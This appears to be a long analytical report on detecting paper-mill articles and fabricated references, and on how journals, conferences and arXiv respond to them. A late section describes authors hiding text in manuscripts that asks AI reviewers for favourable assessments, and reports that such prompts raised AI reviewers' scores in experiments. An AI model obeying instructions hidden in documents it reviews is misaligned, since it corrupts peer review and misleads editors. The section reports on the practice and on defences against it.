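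A further test used 873 papers in which other researchers had found wrong or unverifiable gene sequences or cell lines. The model flagged 72% of them, although it had no information about those faults. This suggests that mill-like wording and faulty materials often occur in the same papers. But gene studies are common among the retracted papers in the training set, so the model could have flagged many of the 873 mainly because of their topic.

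### What the classifier's flag proves

A flag means that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of retracted mill papers. Scancar and colleagues list several possible reasons for this besides model error. A mill may have written the paper, or its authors may have committed other misconduct. Honest authors may have modelled their abstract on a mill paper without knowing it came from a mill. A mill may also have copied a genuine paper, in which case the model could flag the original.

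The training labels are also uncertain. Retraction Watch staff assign the "paper mill" label by interpreting publishers' retraction notices, and publishers investigate to different standards. The image experts' list relies on manipulated images, which individuals also produce without a mill. Some papers in both sets may therefore not come from mills, and some of the controls may be undetected mill papers.

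Even if every label were right, many flags could be false. Scancar and colleagues calculate that about 30% would be, assuming that 10% of cancer papers come from mills. Their assumption matters a great deal, as does the choice of test. This table gives the share of flags that would be correct:

| Share of papers from mills | With a false-positive rate of 4.4% | With a false-positive rate of 0.9% |
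|---|---|---|
| 3% | 38% | 76% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |

The correct and false flags must add up to the observed 9.87% of papers, which narrows the range. With the error rates from the Retraction Watch test, about 6.7% of the papers would come from mills and 59% of the flags would be correct. With the rates from the other test, 10.4% of the papers would come from mills and 92% of the flags would be correct. Between 21,000 and 108,000 of the 261,245 flagged papers would then be false positives.

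The lower false-positive rate, 0.9%, is probably too optimistic. Both tests compared suspected mill papers with controls from prestigious journals or countries with few known cases, and left out most of the literature in between. A routine but genuine study that measures one gene in 60 patients will resemble a mill paper more closely than an article in *Cell* does. The false-positive rate for such studies could be far higher, and the published tests cannot measure it.

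In *The landscape of biomedical research*, González-Márquez, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) mapped biomedical papers by the similarity of their abstracts. Retracted papers clustered in areas such as cancer drugs and microRNA (small molecules that regulate genes). In one small region, 11.8% of the papers had been retracted, and González-Márquez and colleagues suggest that others nearby may require investigation. This is a reasonable way to choose where to look, but almost nine in ten papers in that region had not been retracted, so a paper's position there is weak evidence against its authors.

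The classifier's output is also hard to check. An editor can show an author a wrong gene sequence or a copied photograph and ask for an explanation. BERT produces a probability without identifying the features behind it, so the author has nothing specific to answer. Three journals already run the model on cancer submissions, but they never reject a manuscript because of its score alone.

### Who bears the errors

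The model flagged 36% of the cancer papers whose first author worked in China, 20% of those from Iran and 2% of those from the United States. Some of this difference is surely real, because authors at Chinese institutions account for most known mill papers. But a model trained on those papers might partly learn to recognise how Chinese researchers write or which subjects they study.

Scancar and colleagues consider this unlikely to be a serious problem. They argue that a model reacting to a Chinese style of writing should not miss so many papers from China, whose authors wrote 90% of the missed mill papers but 47% of all the test papers. The comparison is misleading because half of the test papers were controls, and few of those came from China. About 90% of all the mill papers must therefore have come from China, roughly the same share as among the missed ones.

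The risk to honest authors depends on how often the model flags genuine Chinese papers, and the tests contain very few of these. Among the 275 controls in the Retraction Watch test, we would expect about 14, all from four elite journals. If the true false-positive rate for Chinese papers is 0.9%, mills would have to produce about 40% of China's cancer papers to explain why the model flagged 36% of them, and about 2,600 of the flagged papers would be genuine. If the rate is 20%, the mills' share would be about 23%, and about 76,000 of the flagged papers would be genuine. The published results fit both cases. Scancar and colleagues recommend verifying a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers by hand, which is the only good way to determine the false-positive rate.

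The risk of a false flag also depends on the subject. The model flagged 22% of papers on gastric cancer and 20% on liver cancer, but under 2% in epidemiology. Gastric and liver cancer are common in China, so many honest specialists there study them. Epidemiologists face less risk of false flags, but the model was slightly more likely to miss mill papers in their field. It may therefore be poor at finding the formulaic health-survey papers, whose wording differs from that of gene studies.

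Language can also be a problem for detectors of AI-written text, which some publishers use, because many researchers who are not native speakers of English correct their writing with AI. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* notes that earlier studies had not measured whether detectors treat such AI-assisted text fairly. A flag for AI text is in any case weak evidence that a paper came from a mill, because honest and dishonest authors now use the same AI tools.

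### Links among authors, editors and submissions

Other screening tools check who wrote, edited or submitted a manuscript instead of its text. Richardson and colleagues studied the networks of authors, editors and journals that make large-scale fraud possible. A mill needs customers and benefits from an editor who accepts its manuscripts, so the same names may recur across papers with no scientific connection.

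Porter and McIntosh (2024), in *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises*, looked for researchers whose publication records fit the profile of someone who buys authorship. To test the profile, they checked how many of these researchers' papers contained tortured phrases or appeared in the Retraction Watch database, and compared the tortured-phrase results with random sets of papers from the same period. They also looked for papers that cite problematic work, on the assumption that mill papers tend to cite one another. The test is sensible because it uses evidence from outside the profile. But the unusual sets of co-authors that the profile looks for can also result from a large clinical trial, a change of job or a new collaboration.

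Retraction Watch's *Thousands of research studies violate journal policies* (2026) describes a tool that compares each paper's authors with the past co-authors of the editor who handled it. The tool found more than 10,000 papers from two publishers that broke the journals' rules on such relationships. These breaches do not show that anyone sold a paper. In a small field, an editor may have worked with most of the people qualified to write on a subject.

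Duplicate submissions are harder for a single journal to detect. A mill that sends one manuscript to five publishers may go unnoticed because each sees only its own copy. The STM Integrity Hub, run by a trade association of scientific publishers, lets members check for duplicates across journals, publishers and submission systems (The Scholarly Kitchen, *The Research Integrity Hub*, 2024). A match may also come from an honest author who submits to a second journal before the first has recorded a withdrawal, or from an impatient individual who submits to several journals at once, which most journals forbid.

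The Hub grew from about 20,000 submissions a month in May 2024 to 125,000 in September 2025. It combines 15 tools, and STM (2025) reports that more than 35 publishers use it and that it intercepts about 1,000 suspected mill submissions a month. That is 0.8% of the manuscripts, whereas GIJN reports that Wiley's own tool flags up to one in seven. The two figures measure different things, because an interception presumably follows some review and a flag comes before it. Neither figure measures how many of the suspicions were correct. Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026) reports that the Hub covers only a limited share of the world's publishers. A mill can therefore still send duplicates to journals outside it.

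Combining many tools catches more mill papers but raises more false alarms. If each of 15 tools wrongly flagged 2% of sound manuscripts, and their errors were unrelated, 26% of sound manuscripts would receive at least one flag. Only 3.5% would receive two or more, so requiring a second flag would remove most of these false alarms. In practice, some errors have a common cause. A genuine gene study with a mislabelled cell line could resemble retracted papers in its wording and also fail a check of its materials. Two flags are much more convincing when they concern unrelated problems, such as a copied photograph and a duplicate submission.

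### Fabricated references as a signal

Fabricated references appeared alongside other signs of fraud before ChatGPT existed. In 2021, Cabanac and colleagues found citations of nonexistent literature in some of the dubious articles that contained tortured phrases. Paraphrasing software may have created some of these citations by rewording real titles in copied reference lists.

More recent evidence suggests a link between fabricated references and paper mills, but it is limited. CIDRAP reports that the *Lancet* audit found 15 fabricated references in 11 papers from a single surgical journal. The papers shared two core authors but covered subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. That range of subjects from the same authors is more suspicious than the references themselves. The researchers called such patterns consistent with paper mills and named increased mill activity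 as one possible reason for the overall rise in fabrication. They did not show that a mill produced any of these papers.

Most fabricated references probably come from ordinary authors who used a language model, since affected papers usually contain only one or two. Paper mills also have a reason to cite real papers. Scancar and colleagues note that mills often cite their own products, possibly as a service to clients who pay for citations, and an invented reference would not add to a client's citation count. A reference list full of irrelevant or retracted papers may therefore be a better sign of a mill than one with an invented entry. The Problematic Paper Screener has a detector, "Feet of Clay", for papers that cite retracted work.

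The classifier's results also can't establish how closely fabricated references and paper mills are connected. Scancar and colleagues left out review articles, which had the highest fabrication rate in the *Lancet* audit, and the share of papers they flagged peaked in 2022, before fabricated references became common. For now, a fabricated reference is mainly evidence that nobody checked the reference list. A better test would check whether the references in retracted mill papers exist, and do the same for other papers from the same journals and years. If the mill papers contained clearly more fabricated references, editors could treat one as evidence that a mill wrote the manuscript.

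## How journals, conferences and preprint servers use the results

Journals and conferences used to rely on authors and peer reviewers to check references, but neither group does so reliably. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of researchers said they paste in reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly. The first figure represents 39 of 94 valid responses and has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Both figures may be too low, because people tend to under-report their own carelessness.

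In 2025, NeurIPS instructed its reviewers to flag hallucinations. Goldman reports that at least three reviewers read each submission, yet GPTZero still found fabricated references in accepted papers (*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, 2026). Several venues now run a detection program first and have people check what it flags. These venues differ in who confirms a flag, whether the author can respond, and what the penalty is.

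### ICLR: checks during review

While reviewers were still assessing papers for ICLR 2026, GPTZero scanned 300 of the 20,000 submissions, published the fabricated references it found and began working with the organisers. The conference already treated hallucinated references as a breach of its code of ethics and *desk-rejected* papers containing them, meaning that the organisers turned them down without completing the review (ICLR, 2025). At first, the organisers used detectors of AI-written text only to select papers for a closer look, and acted only if an area chair (a researcher who oversees the reviews of a group of papers) or a senior area chair found concrete evidence. Reviewers whose own reviews contained hallucinated references also risked having their submissions rejected.

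The organisers later checked the references in all submissions. ICLR (2026) describes the procedure:

1. A program extracted the references and looked for them in several databases and on the web.
2. Area chairs examined the flagged references.
3. The program chairs, who run the selection of papers, checked every flagged reference again.
4. The conference desk-rejected all papers with a confirmed hallucinated reference and gave the authors a way to appeal.

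At least three people examined each flagged paper because the program raised many false flags, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English and no database listed the translation.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in the submissions and flagged 9,000 for people to check. At five minutes each, checking them once would take 750 hours.

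ICLR's program chairs told Naddaf and Quill that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references, but declined to say how many of these they had rejected. The conference desk-rejected 779 submissions for all reasons, including collusion and harassment after a data leak, so at least about 200 flagged manuscripts must have passed the human check or been withdrawn. ICLR gives no figures for appeals, so the number of wrongful rejections is unknown.

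### ACL and NeurIPS: the same fault, different consequences

ACL 2026 ran its automated check much later, on the final versions that authors submit after acceptance. Program chairs and senior area chairs reviewed every flagged reference to confirm that the cited work did not exist. ACL reports that more than 100 accepted papers cited nonexistent literature, and the organisers rejected all of them, whether a person or a language model had produced the reference.

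The statement does not mention any chance for authors to explain themselves before the decision. In a later update, the organisers announced that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so the penalty is a delay and a new review rather than a permanent ban. The program chairs acknowledged that some authors may already have made travel plans.

Because this penalty came so late, it wasted hours that reviewers had spent on these papers. Reviewers had also caught other nonexistent references, which led to earlier rejections. The same program could have found most of the remaining cases at submission, before review. ACL says its final check could use an automated system because the papers no longer had to be anonymous, but a checker that runs on the organisers' own computers would avoid most confidentiality problems.

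NeurIPS was initially more lenient. In January 2026, its board told Goldman that incorrect references in 1.1% of papers would not necessarily invalidate the papers' content. The handbook for its next conference is firmer, making authors responsible for all references and classing hallucinated citations as a violation of the code of conduct (NeurIPS, 2026). But that passage sets no penalty, whereas one fabricated reference would get a paper rejected at ICLR or ACL. The handbook is more specific about plagiarism. Accused authors can respond, and the listed sanctions include rejection of all their papers under consideration.

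### arXiv's one-year ban

404 Media reports that in May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced that arXiv would impose a one-year ban on anyone whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. His examples were hallucinated references, leftover chatbot comments and instructions to replace placeholder data with real results. After the ban, arXiv would post the author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted them. Tay notes that Dietterich announced this on the social network X and not on an official arXiv page, though he also explained the policy to *Nature*.

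According to TechSpot, moderators must verify the evidence before arXiv imposes a penalty, and authors can appeal before a ban becomes final. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) in July that an algorithm looks for suspect papers and readers can report those it misses. He described a somewhat milder penalty than Dietterich did. After the one-year ban, an author can ask for reinstatement, and arXiv requires peer-reviewed work first only in some cases. It typically lifts all restrictions after three peer-reviewed papers.

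arXiv generally holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to appear on the paper. Somebody who never touched the bibliography could therefore lose access for a year because of a colleague's mistake. This gives every author a reason to check the references, but it is harsh on a student who has little control over the final draft. For collaborations with thousands of members, arXiv would leave the main punishment to the collaboration. It would generally refer anyone who added an author without that person's knowledge to the relevant institution.

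Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* raises the main practical objection in its title. Zhao and colleagues estimated that arXiv papers contained about 3,350 fabricated references in August 2025. Even if each affected paper had three, strict enforcement would mean suspending authors on more than 1,100 papers from that month. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that suspect submissions already put a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators. He did not say how many authors arXiv had suspended or how many had appealed. arXiv will probably punish the most obvious cases and miss many others.

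### How journals respond to a flag

Journals can send a doubtful reference back to the author more easily than conferences can, because they have no conference date to meet. Most large publishers now use some form of automated screening, though it does not always target fabrication. In April 2025, Springer Nature announced an in-house tool that checks submissions for irrelevant references. Chris Graf, its research integrity director, told Retraction Watch that the company was still exploring how to deal with hallucinated references, because simple tools can produce false positives.

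Frontiers developed a tool that looks for hallucinated, irrelevant and retracted references. It flags possible problems in about 5% of manuscripts, but Elena Vicario, the publisher's head of research integrity, told Naddaf and Quill that some of the flags are wrong. Because the 5% also includes false alarms and manuscripts flagged for irrelevant or retracted references, it is not an estimate of how many manuscripts contain fabricated references. IOP Publishing uses Veracity, a tool it bought from the company Grounded AI, to check submissions to all the journals it owns.

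According to Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, the journal screens submissions automatically for duplicated content and references that no database can verify, and editors investigate doubtful references later in the process (*National Business Daily*, 2026). If they find hallucinated references, they reject the paper, even if acceptance is under way, and tell the authors why. If the problem is widespread, the journal may also contact the authors' institution and recommend better training in the use of AI. Kleinert acknowledged that current tools cannot reliably recognise highly realistic AI-generated references, so the journal still depends on editors and reviewers.

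Other publishers described their responses to Naddaf and Quill:

| Publisher or journal | What happens to a submission with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| Springer Nature | The publisher withdraws it from consideration |
| Sage, Taylor & Francis | Editors may reject it, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Wiley | Editors may ask the author to clarify minor issues |
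| *Review of International Political Economy* | The editor rejects it and forbids resubmission |

Taylor & Francis publishes the journal in the last row, so what happens to a manuscript can depend on the editor as well as the publisher. Alison Johnston, one of the journal's two lead editors, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses iThenticate, a plagiarism checker, to find references that only partly match published bibliographies, then searches for the suspicious ones by hand. Her rate is far above Frontiers' 5%, even though she had checked her cases. One month at one journal is a small sample, but it suggests that the share of manuscripts with fake references can be much higher among submissions than among published papers.

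Joe Shockman, Grounded AI's chief executive, told Naddaf and Quill that Veracity flags about ten times as many potentially problematic references in submissions as in publications, which suggests that publishers remove many before publication. However, Grounded AI sells Veracity, and the journals in its pilot programmes may have had unusually severe problems. Zhao and colleagues estimated that most fabricated references in preprints remained after publication. Both could be right if journals reject many manuscripts with fabricated references but rarely correct the references in those they accept.

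Screening does not catch everything. Naddaf and Quill used Veracity to examine more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, all of which said that they check references. *Nature*'s reporters then searched by hand for the references in the 100 most suspicious publications. They found at least one apparently nonexistent work in 65, found only real references in 22, and could not settle the other 13. Each of the five publishers had more than five publications with references that the reporters could not validate.

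The 22 false alarms also show why authors need a chance to respond, since the program had rated these cases the most suspicious. Careful authors can be wrongly flagged too. Tay ran a checker on 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools that retrieve real papers. The checker marked seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven existed. Some lacked DOIs, and others were listed in the databases under slightly different titles. An author could resolve such a flag by sending the editor a link.

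### Correcting papers already in print

Once a paper is published, correction depends on someone reporting the problem and the journal acting on it, which can happen quickly. In early 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, the computer scientist behind the Problematic Paper Screener, that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The reference garbled the details of his 2021 preprint on tortured phrases and listed it as a *Nature* article. He reported the error on PubPeer in January, and the journal corrected it in March. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that the error came from a ChatGPT suggestion and did not affect the conclusions.

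Springer Nature's *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* has been much slower to act. In November 2025, it published an article that criticised PubPeer as open to misuse and cited a nonexistent *Nature* article, supposedly by a cofounder of Retraction Watch. PubPeer users soon pointed out five references that did not seem to exist and three with wrong DOIs or links. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the article was still unchanged in November 2026. Investigating an author's conduct can reasonably take months, but an editor can search for eight references in an afternoon and warn readers in the meantime.

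Jessica Waite, a hospital librarian, could not find two sources cited in an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*, then found that 12 of its 14 references did not exist. The author, a psychologist, said she had sent the journal the wrong draft. She gave Retraction Watch a new list of 21 sources, of which its reporters could verify only four, and then a third list of 25 that all appeared to be real. She said the article's claims remained unchanged. According to Tay, the journal later retracted the article. That seems right, because real references supplied afterwards do not show that she relied on those sources when she wrote it.

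Articles written by journal editors can also contain fabricated references. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis is investigating an opinion piece on academic freedom by two of its journal editors. Publishers should therefore screen editorials as well as research papers.

People falsely named as authors often learn of it only by chance, as Cabanac did. The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly*, however, wrote to the scholar Sarah S. Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes her surprise at the message.

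### Should one fabricated reference lead to retraction?

In a commentary published with the *Lancet* audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue that journals should retract every published paper that contains a hallucinated reference. Their two main arguments, according to Retraction Watch, are that people who agree to be authors accept responsibility for the whole paper and that the threat of retraction might make them check their references more carefully.

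David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision to retract should depend on how far the fabricated reference supports the study's results. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, agrees. He would retract a paper if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, but thinks a transparent correction is more proportionate for one or two incidental ones. Most of the affected papers in his audit had only one or two, so the choice between retracting and correcting such papers would greatly affect the number of retractions.

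A reference's role is easiest to judge in a systematic review, which uses the cited studies as its data. Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini argue that a fabricated reference in such a review amounts to data fabrication and should count as research misconduct if it directly supports the findings. Naddaf and Quill report that Hosseini still wants a public correction when the fabricated reference is less important, even if the authors disclosed their use of AI.

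However, a journal can retract an unreliable paper without accusing anyone of misconduct. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that the author's institution has to decide whether it occurred.

Much of the disagreement is about what a fabricated reference reveals about the rest of the paper. Dietterich argues that readers cannot trust anything in a paper whose authors did not check the AI's output, and ACL likewise considers the whole document compromised. The NeurIPS board said in its defence that the authors may have known the right source and used a model only to format the entry. *Machine learning research is not serious research* asks what one can conclude about a paper's quality from a single such error. That depends on how the error arose, which is rarely clear from the reference alone.

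Graf told Naddaf and Quill that Springer Nature corrects a published paper with fabricated references if the authors can document where the error occurred, for example in a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper is reliable. He added that fabricated references more often reflect broader problems with the content.

A reader who commented on the Retraction Watch report raised another objection to automatic retraction, which is that authors also cite real papers for claims those papers do not support, and journals do not retract every article that does this. Such errors are so common in medical articles that retracting every paper that contains one would remove much of the medical literature. Supporters of automatic retraction can reply that an author may honestly misunderstand a real paper but cannot have read one that does not exist. This difference is a good reason to investigate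 a fabricated reference more urgently, but it does not establish that the paper's results are wrong.

Resnik and Topaz's policy is better for published papers. An editor can ask the authors to provide the source they meant to cite and explain how the error arose, then check whether the source supports the sentence. If they cannot provide a source, or if the paper's conclusions depended on the invented work, the editor should retract the paper. Automatic retraction without a manual check would be risky, because some of the references that the *Lancet* audit classed as fabricated were probably flagged by mistake. A stricter rule is easier to defend at submission, where it could provide most of the deterrence that Bauchner and Rivara want and an editor's mistake would do less damage.

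### A proposal to require fewer references

In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis doubts that better policing will solve the problem, but he first suggests a technical improvement. For every cited work that has a DOI, authors would obtain the official record from the agency that registered it and embed that record in the PDF. A program could then compare the embedded record with the agency's copy and check that the printed reference resembles it. This would avoid most of the extraction errors that cause false flags. Works without a DOI would still need a manual check, and the method cannot show whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

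His main proposal is to stop requiring long reference lists. He argues that they once showed that an author had studied the literature, because compiling them took effort. Now that AI can produce a plausible list in seconds, a long bibliography is no longer good evidence of scholarship. He points out that Einstein's 31-page paper on special relativity contained no references. Under his proposal, authors would cite only the works they need to provide evidence, give credit and establish what is new. An archived record of an AI-assisted literature search would replace much of the usual related-work section.

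Shorter reference lists would give authors fewer opportunities to include a fabricated reference and make manual checks more practical. They could also reduce the harmless but useless citations that authors add to impress reviewers. The example of Einstein is less persuasive, because he could expect readers in his much smaller field to know the relevant work. The proposal would also do little for systematic reviews, which need long lists because the cited studies are their evidence. A search record can show which papers a program retrieved, but an editor would still have to ask whether the author had read them.

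## How the checks hold up when authors adapt

Authors who risk a one-year arXiv ban or an automatic rejection have a strong reason to correct their reference lists before submitting. Careless authors may not do so, because they do not know that a reference is false. Cautious authors can run a free checker first and fix what it flags, and paper mills can study the checks and change the manuscripts they sell. None of the accuracy tests described so far let authors see a checker's flags and revise their manuscripts, so recall under deliberate evasion is unknown for every type of check.

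### Authors who run the checker first

The published accuracy figures apply best to careless authors, and there may be more of their work to check. Before 2023, last authors whose arXiv papers had nonexistent references had published far less than their peers, but Zhao and colleagues found that this gap had closed by 2025.

Cautious authors can remove every flag before submitting if they have the same tool as the journal. This often improves the paper, because they find the intended source or drop a claim that has none. But they can also clear a flag by deleting the reference and keeping the claim, or by substituting a real paper they haven't read.

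A fabricated reference misleads readers, but it can also be useful as evidence that nobody looked up the source. Fabricated references were more common in manuscripts that arXiv rejected, which suggests that they often accompany other faults. In İlter's audit of survey papers, the paper with four fabrications also had the most wrong identifiers, and the paper with seven had the most partial matches.

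However, most citations of unread sources probably never involved a fabricated reference. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of authors who cite a paper have read it. The rest probably copied the reference from another paper's list, and a copied reference usually leads to a real work. Journals should therefore encourage authors to run a checker, since the corrections help every reader and the fabricated references they remove revealed only a small share of unread sources. But journals should not treat a clean result as evidence that the authors read their sources.

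When authors check their references before submitting, a journal's flags also become less reliable. In the earlier example of 10,000 references, CiteAudit raised 29 correct flags and 514 false ones. Suppose half the fabricated references came from authors who ran CiteAudit themselves and removed the fabrications it caught. The journal would then get about 14 correct flags, but real papers would still trigger the 514 false ones, so precision would fall from 5.3% to 2.7%. If all authors did this and CiteAudit always gave the same answer for the same reference, every remaining flag would be false. The journal would need a different checker to find the one or two fabrications that CiteAudit cannot detect.

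### From invented references to irrelevant ones

The newest models rarely invent references when they choose their own sources, and search tools can make invention almost impossible. Tay describes one such design, in which a database gives each stored passage a unique code and the model writes only this code beside its statement. An ordinary program confirms that the search returned the passage, then replaces the code with the stored reference. The model never writes a title or an author's name, but it can still attach the code to a sentence that the passage does not support.

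When an author has already written a sentence and wants a citation for it, an older model might have invented a suitable paper. A search tool will probably return a real paper in most cases, even if none supports the sentence, and a real paper will pass any existence check.

No one seems to have measured this shift directly. The closest evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who studied papers that contained both real and nonexistent references. They compared the real ones with the reference lists of papers from the same month and subfield that had equally long lists. The real references in the first group favoured more productive and more highly cited authors. The fabricated references had a similar bias. Real researchers named in the fabricated references had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

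This suggests that models influence far more of a reference list than the few entries they invent. The real references may still be relevant, because a well-known researcher's paper may be the right source. The cardiology study described earlier does not show otherwise, because its "misattributions" may have been wrong identifiers.

A better study would have people compare statements with their sources in papers from the same journals, published before 2022 and after 2026. Detecting a rise from 17%, the error rate in medicine, to 20% would take roughly 2,600 statements from each period, and more if errors cluster within papers. Until someone does this, a fall in fabricated references will not be good evidence that authors are citing more carefully.

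### How a nonexistent work gains a record

An author can also pass an existence check by citing a nonexistent work that is already in a database. This is mainly a problem with Google Scholar, which creates an entry from a reference list alone when it cannot match a reference to any document it has indexed. The practice helps it cover books that exist only in print, but it also creates entries for fabricated references, which then accumulate citations as entries for real works do.

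Tay suspects that Google Scholar requires several papers to cite a work before it creates an entry, though its exact rule is not public. The entry's details can then spread to library catalogues and reference managers. Some papers that cite the nonexistent work with 43 citations are dated 2019 and 2021, so the error may predate ChatGPT. However, Tay doubts that the dates are reliable in such poor sources.

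Web searches can also make a fake reference look real. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find this work, it replied that the paper existed and gave as evidence another journal's page that cited it. A paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference as fake, but its answers varied with the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues accept any work that at least three papers have cited. This rule was sensible when most invented titles appeared only once, since three authors were unlikely to invent the same title independently. It fails once authors copy a fabricated reference from one another, because the reference counts as real after its third citation. The rule also assumes that the citing papers are independent, which is a poor assumption when they come from the same paper mill.

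Zhao and colleagues report that references with a Google Scholar entry but no real publication behind them have increased steeply since 2024 in all four of their collections. They warn that this could weaken the databases that detection depends on. It is less clear how many of these entries result from copying. İlter considers it an open question whether later papers copy published fabrications, and suggests tracing the fabrications' unusual combinations of title, authors and identifier to find out.

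A safer rule would require a record that does not come from reference lists, such as the publisher's page, a catalogue entry from a library that holds a copy, or the full text. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create entries for unmatched references, which makes them better evidence, but Tay points out that they may link a garbled reference to a real paper with a similar title. This rule would also flag more genuine works that are hard to find, so a checker should mark a work known only from citations as unconfirmed and leave the decision to a person.

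### Which signs of organised fraud last

Tortured phrases result from authors using synonym-swapping software to evade plagiarism checks. Language Log's *Tortured phrases, LLMs, and Goodhart's Law* traces this software to spammers who filled networks of fake web pages with reworded text to mislead search engines.

A language model can reword text without leaving odd synonyms. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, tested three machine-reworded versions of published health studies. No single source matched more than 5% of the text, the level above which they would expect an editor to look more closely, and none of the versions contained tortured phrases. This pilot used only three manuscripts and one plagiarism checker, so it cannot give a general evasion rate.

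We would therefore expect tortured phrases to become rarer, but no published count seems to show a decline. The Problematic Paper Screener shows results by year, and its list was still being updated in June 2026. The yearly totals would be hard to interpret without the number of papers searched each year. A drop in recent years could also mean that nobody has yet added the newest phrases to the screener's list.

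Signs of AI writing have already lost most of their value for identifying papers from paper mills. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) estimates that 89% of open-access biomedical papers contained an excess of AI-associated words by the end of 2025. Suppose 10% of papers come from mills and all of those show the signs. A paper with the signs would then have an 11% chance of coming from a mill (0.10/0.89), barely more than the 10% chance for a paper chosen at random. Individual words also become less reliable over time. Several that researchers had publicised as typical of ChatGPT began to decline in arXiv abstracts in April 2024.

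Checks for repeated study designs have held up better, because rewording a paper does not change its subject. Maupin and colleagues also identified the copycat health-survey papers described earlier. They found 411, covering 156 combinations of a factor and a disease. The yearly number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of papers using the survey only doubled. If the overlap were mostly coincidence, we would expect both numbers to grow at similar rates.

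In 67 cases the duplicates appeared in the same journal, so some editors could have found them by searching their own archives. But the method would miss better-disguised duplicates. Maupin and colleagues also warn that publishers' restrictions on papers using open health data may have sent poor submissions elsewhere instead of reducing their number. Screening for repeated designs will therefore have to cover other datasets and types of study.

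The table extends this reasoning to the other signals. Apart from the figures above, these are judgements and not measurements.

| Signal | Likely future | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tortured phrases | Fading | Language models reword text more naturally |
| Signs of AI writing | Already weak | Most honest authors use the same tools |
| Fabricated references | Fading | Newer models invent fewer, and authors can check first |
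| Copied images | Probably fading | Mills can generate new images |
| Repeated study designs | Lasting | Reusing a template keeps costs low |
| Duplicate submissions and unlikely groups of authors | Lasting | They follow from how mills sell papers |
| Unsupported citations | Lasting | Finding one requires reading the source |

The signals that last are expensive for a paper mill to remove. A mill could write an original study for each customer and submit it to one journal at a time, but this would raise its costs and reduce its output.

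### Hidden text addressed to AI reviewers

Retraction Watch reported on 19 November 2026 that some papers have contained hidden requests to AI reviewers for a favourable assessment. In 2025, *Nature* found such requests in 18 computer-science preprints whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*.

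A program can detect hidden text by comparing the words stored in a file with those a reader can see. Sometimes a simple search is enough. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found hidden text in a preprint this way and reported it on PubPeer. The journal version of that paper did not contain the hidden text, so journals need to scan submitted files as well as published ones.

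Taylor & Francis retracted a different paper for breaching its editorial policies, according to *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (Times Higher Education, 2026). The paper's authors had confirmed inserting the hidden prompt, according to *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026). Retraction is easier to justify here than for a single fabricated reference, because nobody adds a hidden prompt by accident. Guidelines in South Korea now ban the practice, according to *Weekend reads* (Retraction Watch, 2026), but *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* describes publishers' policies as inconsistent.

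One author defended the hidden text as a test of whether reviewers were breaking the rules by using AI. The same commentary rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A genuine test could have asked for something harmless, as NeurIPS 2026 did when it added hidden text that led language models to use telltale phrases in their reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* reports that the method catches misuse but some researchers think it erodes trust.

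A language model that reads the whole manuscript might follow instructions hidden in it, whereas a checker that only looks up titles in databases would not. Tomorrow's Publisher reports that hidden text raised the scores AI reviewers gave in experiments, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on the support and internal checkers described earlier. Until someone does, developers should remove invisible text before the model reads the file and tell the editor it was there.

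### What the defences cost

Using several databases helps only if they obtain their records separately. OpenAlex includes Crossref's records, so a match in both is weaker evidence than it looks. Each additional database also adds delays and refused queries.

Comparing a reference's authors with those in a database fails when the search misses the right record, and it adds false flags. Comparing a paper's references with each other can help. In one survey, İlter found the same two invented co-authors on two different references, which is hard to explain as two separate mistakes.

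Source files are cleaner than PDFs, but only 60.9% of the arXiv submissions in Zhao and colleagues' audit were in LaTeX, and the share is probably far lower in fields where most authors use Word. The embedded records that Spinellis proposes would avoid this problem but would require more work from authors.

If the checks are secret, authors can't clear every flag before submitting, but honest authors also can't use the checks to find their own mistakes, and the results are harder to challenge. A reasonable compromise is to publish the rules and penalties, recommend one open checker, and run a different one after submission. Anyone accused should still receive the evidence.

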